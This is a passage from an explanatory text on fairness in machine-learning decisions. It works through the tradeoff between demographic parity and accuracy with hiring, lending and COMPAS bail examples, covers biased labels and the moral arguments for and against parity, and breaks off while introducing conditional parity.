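Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that when two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Write p(a) for the base rate of group a, s(a) for its selection rate and e(a) for its error rate, and do the same for group b. The theorem is

e(a) + e(b) ≥ |p(a) − p(b)|,

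where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The proof is short:

1. Let m be the share of group a whom the employer wrongly rejects, and f the share whom it wrongly hires. The group's error rate is e(a) = m + f.
2. With no errors, the selection rate would equal the base rate. Wrongful rejections lower it and wrongful hires raise it, so s(a) = p(a) − m + f.
3. The selection rate therefore differs from the base rate by |f − m|, which cannot be more than f + m. So |s(a) − p(a)| ≤ e(a), and the same is true of group b.
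4. Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate, s. The distance from p(a) to s plus the distance from s to p(b) is at least the distance from p(a) to p(b). So |p(a) − p(b)| ≤ |p(a) − s| + |s − p(b)| ≤ e(a) + e(b).

In the two-group example, the base rates are 60% and 40%, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that means at least 200 errors among the 2,000 applicants. The employer can achieve this minimum by using the ability test to decide whom to hire first and selecting the same share of each group, anywhere from 40% to 60%.

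| Selection rate for both groups | Able people rejected in group A | Unable people hired from group B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 60% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Outside that range the total is higher. At a selection rate of 70%, for example, the employer would hire 100 people from group A and 300 from group B who can't do the job.

The proof makes no assumption about how the employer reaches its decisions, so it applies to a manager's judgement as well as to a neural network, and to rules that use group membership as well as rules that ignore it. Better data cannot bring the total below 200. The theorem quantifies an earlier observation, which Zhao and Gordon credit to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor.

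At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference (here 10%) or more. The employer can split the errors evenly by hiring half of each group, or place them all in one group, which then has an error rate of 20%.

### Allowing some difference

Parity is rarely exact in practice. If the selection rates may differ by an amount g, the route from p(a) to p(b) has three parts: from p(a) to s(a), from s(a) to s(b), and from s(b) to p(b). The middle part is at most g, so

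e(a) + e(b) ≥ |p(a) − p(b)| − g.

Every point of permitted difference lowers the minimum by a point, until g reaches the difference in base rates and the minimum is zero.

The four-fifths rule sets a ratio instead of a fixed difference. If the employer keeps hiring 600 people from group A, it must hire at least 0.8 × 600 = 480 from group B. Only 400 people in group B can do the job, so 80 of those hires are errors. If it instead hires 400 people from group B and cuts its hires from group A to 500, it rejects 100 able people. Combinations of the two also produce more than 80 errors.

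If the hypothetical employer must fill exactly 1,000 jobs, each additional hire from group B means one fewer from group A. To pass the four-fifths rule, it would hire 555 people from group A and 445 from group B, making 90 errors. To reach full parity, it would hire 500 from each group and make 200 errors.

### Imperfect predictions and separate thresholds

No real employer has a perfect test. Suppose the invented employer has a model that estimates each applicant's chance of being able to do the job, and that the estimates are right on average in both groups. Among applicants given a 70% chance, for instance, 70% of those in each group can do the job.

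| Estimated chance of being able | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 100 |
| 70% | 200 | 300 |
| 30% | 300 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 400 |

The numbers of able people are still 600 and 400. If someone has a 70% chance of being able, hiring them is an error 30% of the time and rejecting them is an error 70% of the time. To make the fewest errors, the employer should hire everyone whose chance is above 50%. It would select 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, with 200 expected errors in each group, or 400 in total.

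Under parity, the employer has to hire from both groups at the same rate. Whatever the rate, it minimizes expected errors by hiring the highest scorers in each group. If it hired someone from group B with a 30% chance and rejected someone from group B with a 70% chance, swapping them would reduce the expected errors without changing the selection rate. The employer then only has to choose the rate. At 40%, it would hire applicants in group A with a 90% chance and applicants in group B with a chance of 70% or more. At 60%, the thresholds would be 70% for group A and 30% for group B. Either rate gives 480 expected errors, 80 more than without parity.

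Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this result for a more general objective. They studied whether courts should detain defendants before trial, so "selection" here harms the person selected. They assigned a benefit of 1 to detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime, and subtracted c, a number between 0 and 1, for every detention. If p is a defendant's probability of committing such a crime if released, detention has an expected value of p − c. A court therefore maximises the total by detaining everyone for whom p is at least c, using the same threshold for all defendants.

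If the court must also detain equal shares of each group, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each. In one illustration, the court detains white defendants whose risk is at least 10% but black defendants only if theirs is at least 20%. The proof assumes that risk scores vary continuously, which guarantees that thresholds exist for any selection rate and that only one rule is best. The employer's model has just four scores, so several selection rates tie.

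Corbett-Davies and colleagues see a conflict between equal standards and equal detention rates. A single risk threshold can produce very different detention rates across groups, and using separate thresholds to equalise them means holding people with the same risk to different standards. American employers cannot legally use separate cutoffs on employment tests, so they might have to pursue parity by a less accurate method.

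### Who bears the errors

The two ways of equalising the employer's selection rates each add 80 errors, but affect different people. If the employer hires 40% of each group, it rejects 200 applicants in group A who have a 70% chance of being able, and 140 of them could have done the job. Group B's applicants gain nothing, since the employer hires the same 400 of them as before. If it hires 60% of each group, everyone it would have hired without parity still gets a job. It also hires 200 people from group B who have a 30% chance of being able. Of these, 140 cannot do the work, and 60 can but would otherwise have had no opportunity to show it.

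The relative size of the groups affects which option the employer prefers. Suppose it has the perfect ability test again, but 1,900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, with the same base rates. To hire 40% of each group, it would reject 380 able people from group A. To hire 60% of each, it would hire only 20 unable people from group B. It would choose the second option, and its overall error rate would be 1%. But the error rate in group B would be 20%, which is the minimum the theorem allows for the sum of the two groups' error rates.

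Zhao and Gordon point out that their theorem gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, while overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger group. An employer that reports only overall accuracy could therefore show a tiny loss in accuracy even if it is making poor decisions about a minority.

### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

Being selected by mistake can also harm the person selected. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines this with a model of a bank. Each applicant's credit score determines their chance of repaying a loan, regardless of group. The bank earns money when a borrower repays and loses money when one defaults. Repaying raises the borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it.

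To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose the bank earns $100 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $400 when a borrower defaults. Repaying raises the borrower's score by 50 points, and defaulting lowers it by 100.

| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$50 | +35 |
| 70% | −$50 | +5 |
| 50% | −$150 | −25 |

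The bank loses money on borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying, although the loan helps them on average. A loan to someone with a 50% chance is bad for both the bank and the borrower.

Suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The other group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 have a 90% chance and 200 have a 50% chance. A bank that only wants to maximise profit lends to 80% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one. The smaller group's average score, including applicants who get no loan, rises by 7 points.

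Under demographic parity, the bank could lend to 20% of each group, but it would lose hundreds of profitable customers. Its most profitable choice is to lend to 80% of each. It then expects 28 defaults in the smaller group instead of 2, and that group's average score falls 2 points below where it was before anyone borrowed, even though the rule was meant to help the group.

If the larger group had only 200 applicants, in the same proportions, the bank would have less to gain from a high lending rate. Under parity, it would do best to lend to 40% of each group. The smaller group's average score would then rise by 8 points, a slightly better result than without parity.

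Liu and colleagues prove that parity can raise a disadvantaged group's average score if it makes the bank lend somewhat more to that group, but can lower it if the bank would have to lend far more. The risk of lowering it is greatest when the group is a small part of the population. Profit-maximising lending never lowers a group's average score in their model, provided that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. This condition is plausible because a default can cost a bank the whole loan, while a repayment earns it only the interest.

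These results assume a single round of lending in which a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged and the bank estimates everyone's score correctly. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it already lends the group too little, and parity is more likely to help. In simulations with about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, the outcomes matched the theory.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead try to raise the group's average score directly, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to only the 40 applicants in the smaller group who have at least a 70% chance of repaying. That would cost it $1,000 in expected profit, compared with $7,000 under parity when the larger group has 1,000 applicants. The bank would need a reliable estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which demographic parity does not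 require.

### The Broward County bail data

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss from requiring parity, using records from Broward County, Florida. Courts there used COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed and published the records in 2016, arguing that the scores were biased against black defendants.

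The researchers estimated each defendant's risk of violent crime, using arrests over the following two years, and imagined a court that detained 30% of defendants. If the court detained everyone above a single risk threshold, it would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The researchers then required equal detention rates for the two groups while keeping the total number of detainees the same. Under the best rule that did this, 17% of the detainees were people the court would have released under the single threshold. The court would release an equal number of higher-risk defendants instead, and the researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%.

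Parity changed the outcome for about ten in every hundred defendants, half of them newly detained and half newly released. It detained white defendants with relatively low risk in place of black defendants with relatively high risk. The estimate includes only the immediate effects of detention and crime, and it uses arrests as a proxy for crime.

### Accuracy losses in other data

Most measurements since then have shown small losses in overall accuracy. Zhao and Gordon tested their theorem on records from the 1994 US census, training a neural network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In these records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so under parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7%.

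To reduce the disparity, they added a second network, trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation of the data. They trained the first network both to predict income and to keep the second from predicting sex, and varied the weight on each goal.

| Weight on hiding sex | Difference in selection rates (points) | Overall error rate | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
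|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.6% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 20.1% | 36.0% |

With a weight of 5, the network removed most of the disparity and lost less than one point of accuracy. Increasing the weight to 50 barely reduced the disparity further but lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. A researcher who tried only the highest weight would have concluded that parity required giving up several times more accuracy than it did.

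Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, noticed another problem with such comparisons, because imposing parity on a model often changes how many people it selects, which also changes its accuracy. A university with 500 places cannot admit 600 students to satisfy a fairness rule. The researchers therefore kept the number selected fixed and measured only the effect of selecting different people.

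They trained models on six data sets. For every selection rate from 1% to 100%, they compared selecting the top scorers overall with selecting the same share of top scorers from each group. This table gives the average loss of accuracy across these rates.

| Data set and predicted outcome | Disadvantaged group, share of data | Difference in base rates (points) | Average accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
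| US census: high income | Women, 33% | 19.5 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS: low risk of reoffending | African Americans, 60% | 24.6 | 1.7 |
| Dutch census: high-level occupation | Women, 50% | 29.9 | 2.6 |
| US law students: passing the bar exam | Non-white students, 16% | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| Celebrity photographs: wearing earrings | Men, 39% | 29.8 | 2.6 |
| Skin photographs: skin cancer | People with black skin, 32% | 4.0 | 0.0 |

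The loss of accuracy varies considerably with the selection rate. Goethals and colleagues found that it could be negligible at one rate and very high at another, and that the rates with the largest losses differed between data sets. An employer that selects 1% or 99% of its applicants needs to change only a few decisions to equalise selection rates between groups, so it cannot lose much accuracy. Including such extreme rates therefore lowers the average loss.

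The size of the loss also depends on the measure used. Precision is the share of selected people who have the outcome, such as the share of hires who can do the job. In the celebrity photographs, parity reduced average precision by 6.9 points and accuracy by 2.6 points. An employer filling a few vacancies from a large pool would probably care more about precision, because accuracy also counts all the unsuitable people it correctly turned away.

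### Why the measured losses are smaller than the bound

In the census data, the theorem requires error rates that add up to at least 19.7%. Zhao and Gordon removed most of the disparity while increasing the sum by only two points. This is consistent with the theorem because the minimum covers all errors, including those the model would make anyway, and the sum was already 27.5% before they tried to reduce the disparity.

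The employer's four-score model already makes 400 errors, twice the minimum of 200, and parity still adds 80. That is much less than the 200 it adds with the perfect ability test. In both cases, filling the same 1,000 jobs under parity means replacing 100 people from group A with 100 from group B. With the perfect test, each replacement swaps someone who can certainly do the job for someone who certainly cannot. With the model, it swaps someone who has a 70% chance of being able to do the job for someone who has a 30% chance. Quite often both could do the job, or neither could, so the swap adds no errors. At the extreme, an employer that hires by lottery can equalise its selection rates without becoming any less accurate.

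Goethals and colleagues confirmed this pattern by adding random noise to the census data. As they added more noise, the model became less accurate, and enforcing parity reduced its accuracy by less. When they added noise only to the data for women, parity reduced accuracy by more. The model then identified high earners less reliably among women than among men, so selecting more women led to more mistakes.

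They also altered the data to reduce the difference in base rates, which made the loss of accuracy smaller, as the theorem would suggest. According to Goethals and colleagues, Menon and Williamson (2018) had likewise found that the loss depends on how strongly group membership is correlated with the outcome. Removing some of the women from the data also made the loss smaller, because fewer decisions had to change. Only 16% of the law students were non-white, which may explain why parity reduced accuracy so little among them even though the base rates differed by almost 20 points.

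A small measured loss in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that parity is harmless. The loss may be small because the groups have similar base rates, but it may also be small because the model predicts poorly or one group is small. An employer that replaces a weak model with a better one should expect parity to reduce accuracy more.

### The 2026 study of COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reported a much larger loss of accuracy but argued that most of it should not worry anyone. They also used the Broward County records, and trained a common type of statistical model to reproduce COMPAS's division of defendants into high and low risk. They then used Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit to generate a series of models that traded accuracy for smaller differences in selection rates.

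The most accurate model reproduced the COMPAS label with 76.0% accuracy among Black defendants and 81.9% among other defendants. In a model that labelled almost equal shares of the two groups as low risk, accuracy fell to 52.5% among Black defendants and 78.2% among other defendants.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also checked the two models against records of whether defendants reoffended in the next two years, since agreement with COMPAS does not show this. The percentages below come from their counts for 1,244 people.

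| | Most accurate model | Parity model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded reoffending | 74% | 66% |
| Recorded reoffenders labelled high risk | 210 of 441 | 20 of 441 |
| Other people labelled high risk | 90 of 803 | 3 of 803 |
| Black defendants labelled low risk | 65% | 98% |
| Other defendants labelled low risk | 87% | 99% |

The parity model equalised the groups by labelling almost everyone low risk. This corrected nearly all of the other model's false high-risk labels, but it also missed 95% of the recorded reoffenders. Labelling every defendant low risk would have achieved exact parity and been right 65% of the time, only about one percentage point less than the parity model.

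The rates can be equalised with a smaller loss of accuracy. The most accurate model labelled 218 Black defendants high risk. If a court picked 136 of them at random and treated them as low risk, about 87% of each group would be low risk. Based on the published counts, expected accuracy would be about 70%, a loss of roughly five points instead of eight. Choosing the 136 with the lowest scores should reduce the loss further. Some of the loss in the study therefore came from the particular model and not from parity itself.

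Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe similar results from an earlier study of American mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023). A fairness algorithm reduced the difference in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 points to 1.5. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points for Black applicants and by about 2 points for everyone else. The overall drop was only about 3 points because Black applicants were a small share of the total. The study measured accuracy as agreement with lenders' past decisions, so approving a Black applicant whom a lender had refused counted as an error even if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

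Their main objection to the usual estimates is that arrests are a similarly unreliable label for crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that gets worse at predicting arrests may predict crime just as well, or even better. They conclude that parity does not reduce public safety if it corrects the predictions by no more than the bias in the arrest data.

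That condition is reasonable, but the study does not show that the parity model meets it. Nobody has a record of all the crimes defendants committed, so the researchers could not measure accuracy on actual offending. Racial bias in arrests cannot easily explain the parity model's results for defendants who were not Black. The parity model labelled 171 of the 179 recorded reoffenders in that group low risk, while the most accurate model labelled 124 of them low risk.

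For Black defendants, the accuracy lost under parity depends on how much of the difference in recorded reoffending is real. The records show that 42% of Black defendants and 29% of others reoffended. If the true rates were equal, the theorem would not require any errors under parity, and a sufficiently good predictor could achieve parity without losing accuracy. If half the difference were real, the two groups' error rates under parity would have to add up to at least six or seven percentage points.

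## When a difference in outcome rates is real

How much demographic parity reduces accuracy depends on the difference between the groups' base rates, which employers and courts usually have to estimate from labels. If the labels are wrong, some of the decisions counted as errors under parity may be correct. An analyst therefore needs to know why the recorded rates differ.

### Four reasons why records differ between groups

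Groups may really differ in an outcome. *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks* (Grabowicz, 2022) gives the example of firefighters, who need upper-body strength. A strength requirement may select fewer women because fewer women are strong enough. To check whether the difference is real, a fire service could ask a random sample of men and women to carry a hose up a staircase, and time them with a stopwatch so that nobody's opinion affects the result. If the gap between men and women is about as large as in the records, it is probably real.

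The label may also measure the outcome less accurately for one group than for another. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives the example of arrest records, and a biased manager's ratings cause the same problem in hiring. One test is to compare the label with a measure from another source, such as an anonymous survey of offending or a count of the orders each worker packs. Another is to give the people who produce the labels cases that are identical except for the person's apparent group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) cites an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent American employers invented résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names.

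Some outcomes are missing because the decision-maker never selected the person. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways to fill in the missing outcomes in bail records. An analyst can extrapolate from released defendants, but the predictions may be poor for kinds of defendants whom judges never release. Or the analyst can assume that all defendants of those kinds would have committed crimes, which is convenient but unlikely to be true.

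Missing outcome data can make a difference between groups look larger or smaller than it is. If a bank lends to most applicants in one group but only to the safest in another, the second group's borrowers may repay more often even if its applicants as a whole are no safer. The bank can test for this by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

Missing records and mistaken labels can also cancel each other out. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of the people in each group are able. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 400 members, so 100 are able and 300 are not. Suppose also that 200 of the unable people are missing from the records and a manager has labelled half of the able people unable. The records then cover 200 people and show 50 of them as able. That is a quarter, so the groups look identical despite the manager's errors.

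Finally, a difference can be real because of an earlier injustice. The Black workers in *Griggs* had attended inferior segregated schools, so even a perfect measure of what they had learned might have shown a gap. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias and distinguish it from statistical bias, which is an error in the data. Measuring the outcome more accurately would only confirm the gap, so an investigator has to study its causes, for example by comparing Black workers from segregated schools with similar Black workers from better ones. If the second group did much better, the schools would probably explain part of the gap.

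### Two assumptions and the rules they support

Decision-makers often cannot run these tests, so they rely on assumptions. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the characteristics on which someone would like to base a decision from the data that stand in for them. A college might want students with perseverance, for example, but have only their answers to a survey about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

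- "What you see is what you get" means that the data are accurate. Formally, the distance between any two people in the data differs from the true distance between them by no more than a small number, ε.
- "We're all equal" means that the true characteristics have nearly the same distribution in every group, whatever the data show.

If the data are accurate, a decision-maker can be fair by treating people with similar data similarly, much as Dwork and colleagues proposed. People who are alike will have similar data, so they will receive similar decisions. Demographic parity would then be unfair if the accurate data differed between the groups. In the two-group example, it would make the employer reject able people or hire unable ones.

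If the groups are equal, the recorded difference must come from data collection. Treating people with similar data similarly would then carry that distortion into the decisions. Demographic parity would prevent this by giving the groups equal selection rates. Friedler and colleagues prove that each rule achieves its aim under the matching assumption. They also prove that a yes-or-no decision cannot treat all similar people similarly, since any cutoff separates some people who are almost alike.

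Both assumptions can be wrong, since the groups may differ, but by less than the data suggest. Suppose 600 people in group A can do the job, as the records show, and 500 people in group B can, though the records show only 400. An employer that trusted the records would hire too few people from group B, and one that hired 60% of each group would hire too many from it.

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the disagreement is about what causes differences between groups, not about whether fairness concerns individuals or groups. Some group measures also accept recorded differences in outcome rates. Calibration, for example, requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Binns argues that this measure reflects a belief that differences in base rates result from personal choices or some other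 harmless cause.

### When a constraint makes decisions more accurate

Suppose the employer in the two-group example relies on a manager's labels, and the job no longer requires a certificate. The manager has labelled 600 people in group A and 400 in group B as able. The labels for group A are correct, but the manager wrongly labelled 200 able people in group B as unable. So 600 people in each group are able, and the true base rates are equal.

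If the employer hires everyone labelled able, it makes no errors according to the labels, but it wrongly rejects 200 people. If it hires 600 people from each group, at least 200 of its decisions must disagree with the labels. If the 200 additional hires from group B are the people the manager misjudged, the employer makes no true errors. If it picks them at random from the 600 people labelled unable, only about 67 will be able, and the true errors will rise from 200 to about 267. Parity makes this employer more accurate only if more than half of the additional hires are able.

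Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes lead a model to the right people. They used equal opportunity, which requires the employer to select the same share of able people from each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

During training, the model has to use the labels in place of Y.

Suppose that in each group, 750 people pass a screening test and 250 fail. Of those who pass, 525 are able, as are 75 of those who fail. In group B, the manager overlooks a third of the able people, whether or not they passed, so just under half of those who passed (350 of 750) are labelled able. A model that minimises errors on the labels will hire everyone in group A who passed and reject everyone in group B.

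Under equal opportunity, a model that hired nobody labelled able in group B would also have to hire nobody labelled able in group A, which would cause many errors there. The model makes fewer errors if it hires everyone in both groups who passed. It then hires 525 of the 600 people labelled able in group A and 350 of the 400 in group B, or 87.5% of each.

| | Model without a constraint | Model with equal opportunity |
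|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 750 | 750 |
| Selected from group B | 0 | 750 |
| Errors according to the labels | 700 | 750 |
| True errors | 900 | 600 |

A researcher who used the labels to compare the models would conclude that the constraint added 50 errors, when in fact it prevented 300.

The proof assumes that the groups have equal true base rates, that the best available rule selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both, and that the manager's mistakes are unrelated to the information the model uses. If the manager had overlooked only people with career breaks, the model could learn to reject people in group B with career breaks and still satisfy equal opportunity according to the labels.

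The disadvantaged group must also be small enough, and the predictions good enough, that errors in the other group outweigh the bad labels. If r is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, η the error rate of the best available rule, and ν the share of able people in that group whom the manager mislabels, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0.3 and ν is one third, so the left side is about 0.17 and the constraint works. If the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a third of applicants and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the constraint works for any ν below 1.

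Demographic parity would work in this example too, because hiring everyone who passed selects 75% of each group. Blum and Stangl considered parity inadequate for biased labels, but Sharma and Deshpande later derived conditions under which it also leads to the best rule (*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, 2023).

Parity is less reliable when people are missing from the training data. Suppose half of each group is able and a model can identify the able people perfectly, but half of the able people in group B are missing from the data. The correct rule then selects half of group A but only a third of the recorded people in group B, so a model required to satisfy parity on the recorded data cannot use it. Equal opportunity permits this rule because the rule selects every able person in both groups.

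Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested demographic parity in simulations where they knew the true outcomes. During training, they penalised a model based on the squared difference between the groups' average predicted chances of the favourable outcome. When the groups were truly equal but the labels were biased, models with more equal selection rates predicted the true outcomes more accurately, although they sometimes scored as less accurate against the biased labels.

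They also used the COMPAS records, treating recorded reoffending as the truth and adding label errors. When they removed some people so that the groups had equal reoffending rates, parity again improved accuracy. When they kept the difference between the groups, parity reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they added enough label bias.

In another simulation, Wick and colleagues made favourable outcomes rarer for the disadvantaged group in the training data than in reality. Models that enforced parity using only those data overcompensated and favoured that group, but a model that enforced it on a separate, representative sample without outcome labels did not. An employer with a complete list of applicants could use the same method, because comparing selection rates does not require those labels.

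Another method, reweighting, gives some people's records more influence during training to offset the bias. Blum and Stangl proved that it can correct biased labels under their assumptions, but *How to be fair?* (2024) found that it corrected a biased selection of people but not biased labels. An employer therefore needs to know which kind of bias its data has before choosing a remedy.

Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their result can seem to assume its own conclusion. If the groups are truly equal, a model that selects them at different rates must be wrong about at least one of them. But the result is not automatic, because a model that chooses at random also satisfies parity. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, raise a similar objection to the opposite view, that research on the trade-off presumes that accuracy and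 fairness conflict. Simulations cannot show whether the groups applying to a particular employer truly differ.

### Real differences that began with injustice

Now suppose the original figures are correct and 400 people in group B can do the job. Fewer of them hold the certificate because the only training college turned many of them away. The ability test is accurate, but some people think the employer still should not pass on this disadvantage.

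Friedler and colleagues treat this view as a second reading of "we're all equal", under which a decision-maker should treat groups as equal even if they are not. This reading leads to the same formula, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) that it needs a separate moral defence. They distinguish between the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and measurements of those abilities. Two groups with equal potential may develop different abilities because one has worse schools or less money.

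An example from Binns, in which women have worse credit histories than men, illustrates the case for parity. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, in which case the records are misleading. Or women may more often be single parents, which does make it harder to repay a loan. The women are not responsible for the lenders' favouritism or for unjust social conditions. If it is unfair for them to lose a loan because of the favouritism, the argument goes, it is also unfair for them to lose it because of those conditions.

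Two people who accept the same facts about a group difference can disagree about whether to correct it, because they may disagree about which inherited advantages are unjust. For example, children whose parents read them more bedtime stories may do better on tests. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with that. Luck egalitarians disagree, because they object to inequalities for which people are not responsible.

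Hertweck and colleagues consider a principle based on this argument. It requires parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either biased measurement or injustice has made them look different. They reject it because of two counterexamples.

In the first example, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, and more of their babies develop a severe disorder. Doctors can predict the disorder perfectly before birth and prevent it with a treatment that causes migraines. The doctors should treat exactly the babies who need it, even though this means treating more babies in one group. To equalise the rates, they would have to deny treatment to a baby who needs it or treat one who doesn't, causing migraines for no benefit.

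In the second example, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in spread-out suburbs, and injustice did not cause this difference. The drones would save the most lives by going mainly to the city, but people in the suburbs would then have a much smaller chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires more equal chances, balanced against the number of lives saved. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the first.

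The medical example is also less relevant to hiring. No family wants an unnecessary treatment, but many people want a job they cannot yet do, so a rejected applicant has a complaint that the healthy baby's family lacks. Lending is closer to the medical example, because a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than if the bank had refused the loan.

*Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) defends parity in some cases by distinguishing a prediction from a decision. A college may predict accurately that an applicant who has faced poverty and discrimination will get lower grades, but it does not have to select students by predicted grades alone. The paper cites a 1965 speech in which President Lyndon Johnson compared disadvantage to a race with one runner in shackles. When the officials stop the race, the shackled runner has run ten yards and his opponent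 fifty, so removing the shackles would still leave him forty yards behind.

Critics reply that parity can harm people who did not cause the disparity. If the employer hires fewer people from group A, able applicants lose jobs because of a college they may have had nothing to do with. If it hires more people from group B, some of them cannot do the work, and in a hospital their patients could suffer. Foulds and Pan acknowledge that the most enduring criticism of parity is that it may not reward the people who deserve it. They also quote the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who called any paper that adopts parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed", though he accepted that parity may be reasonable in some applications.

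But using the ability test also harms people. Assuming the groups had equal potential, another 200 people in group B could have done the job if the college had trained them. They lose jobs because the college discriminated, and they are even less responsible for that than the employer is.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who suggested that people differ over when in life society should stop compensating for circumstances and hold individuals responsible for their own choices. The case for equal rates is stronger for the college than for the employer, because the college can give people the ability they lack. Public funding for training would spread the cost more widely instead of leaving it to one firm or its applicants.

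Disparate-impact law divides responsibility between employers and applicants. Under the causation step, Duke Power was held responsible for turning inferior schooling into unequal selection rates, although it did not run the schools. But if an employer proves business necessity, the applicants bear the loss unless the plaintiff can offer a suitable alternative. With the ability test, the people the college turned away bear it.

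Changing either step would move the burden. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's stricter standard of causation, a plaintiff who could trace a gap in test scores to bad schools might lose before the employer had to justify its test. European courts can move it the other way by rejecting even a necessary practice if it does too much harm.

Grabowicz warns that employers can also abuse the necessity defence by using irrelevant requirements as a pretext for discrimination. He compares this to redlining, in which banks refused services to neighbourhoods where most residents were people of colour.

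Biased labels make such requirements harder to detect. If a model reproduces a manager's mistakes, a rejected applicant could challenge it only with another measure of who could do the job, such as a work trial, which the employer may never have run.

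## Definitions that allow for legitimate differences

Demographic parity compares all applicants in one group with all applicants in another. A court considering a justification compares only people who are equally suited to the job. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness intended to make this narrower comparison. These definitions allow groups to have different selection rates for some reasons but not others, so somebody has to decide which reasons are legitimate.

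### Comparing people with the same qualifications

Conditional demographic parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal among people who share the same legitimate characteristics. If R stands for those characteristics, the requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, R = r) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, R = r)

for every possible value r. If R is whether someone holds a certificate, the employer must select the same share of certificate holders from each group, and the same share of everyone else. The overall selection rates can still differ if one group has more certificate holders.

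The certificate is a natural choice for R in the two-group example, because nobody can do the job without one. The ability test selects 600 of the 750 certificate holders in group A and 400 of the 500 in group B, which is 80% of each, and it selects nobody without a certificate, so it satisfies conditional parity. The diploma rule selects 450 of the 750 certificate holders in group A and 200 of the 500 in group B, or 60% and 40%, so it fails. Conditional parity therefore distinguishes two rules that overall selection rates could not.

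Now suppose the employer persuades an analyst that the diploma is the legitimate characteristic. The results are reversed:

| Rule | People compared | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | Certificate holders | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Diploma rule | Certificate holders | 60% | 40% | Fails |
| Ability test | Diploma holders | 60% | 40% | Fails |
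| Diploma rule | Diploma holders | 100% | 100% | Passes |

The diploma rule passes trivially because it selects everyone with a diploma and nobody without one. Any rule passes if the analyst compares only people with the same value of the characteristic the rule uses. The analyst therefore has to know whether the job requires a certificate or a diploma before using the formula, and a court asks the same question when it considers business necessity.

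A lottery can satisfy conditional parity as well as demographic parity. If the employer hired a random 80% of certificate holders, only about 800 of its 1,000 hires could do the job.

### Explained and unexplained disparities

Kamiran and Calders originally counted the whole difference in selection rates as discrimination. With a third researcher, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, they divided the difference into a part that a legitimate characteristic explains and a part that it does not. The explained part is

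Σ P\*(r) × [P(R = r | A = a) − P(R = r | A = b)],

where Σ means adding up the results for every value r, and P\*(r) is the average of the two groups' selection rates among people with that value:

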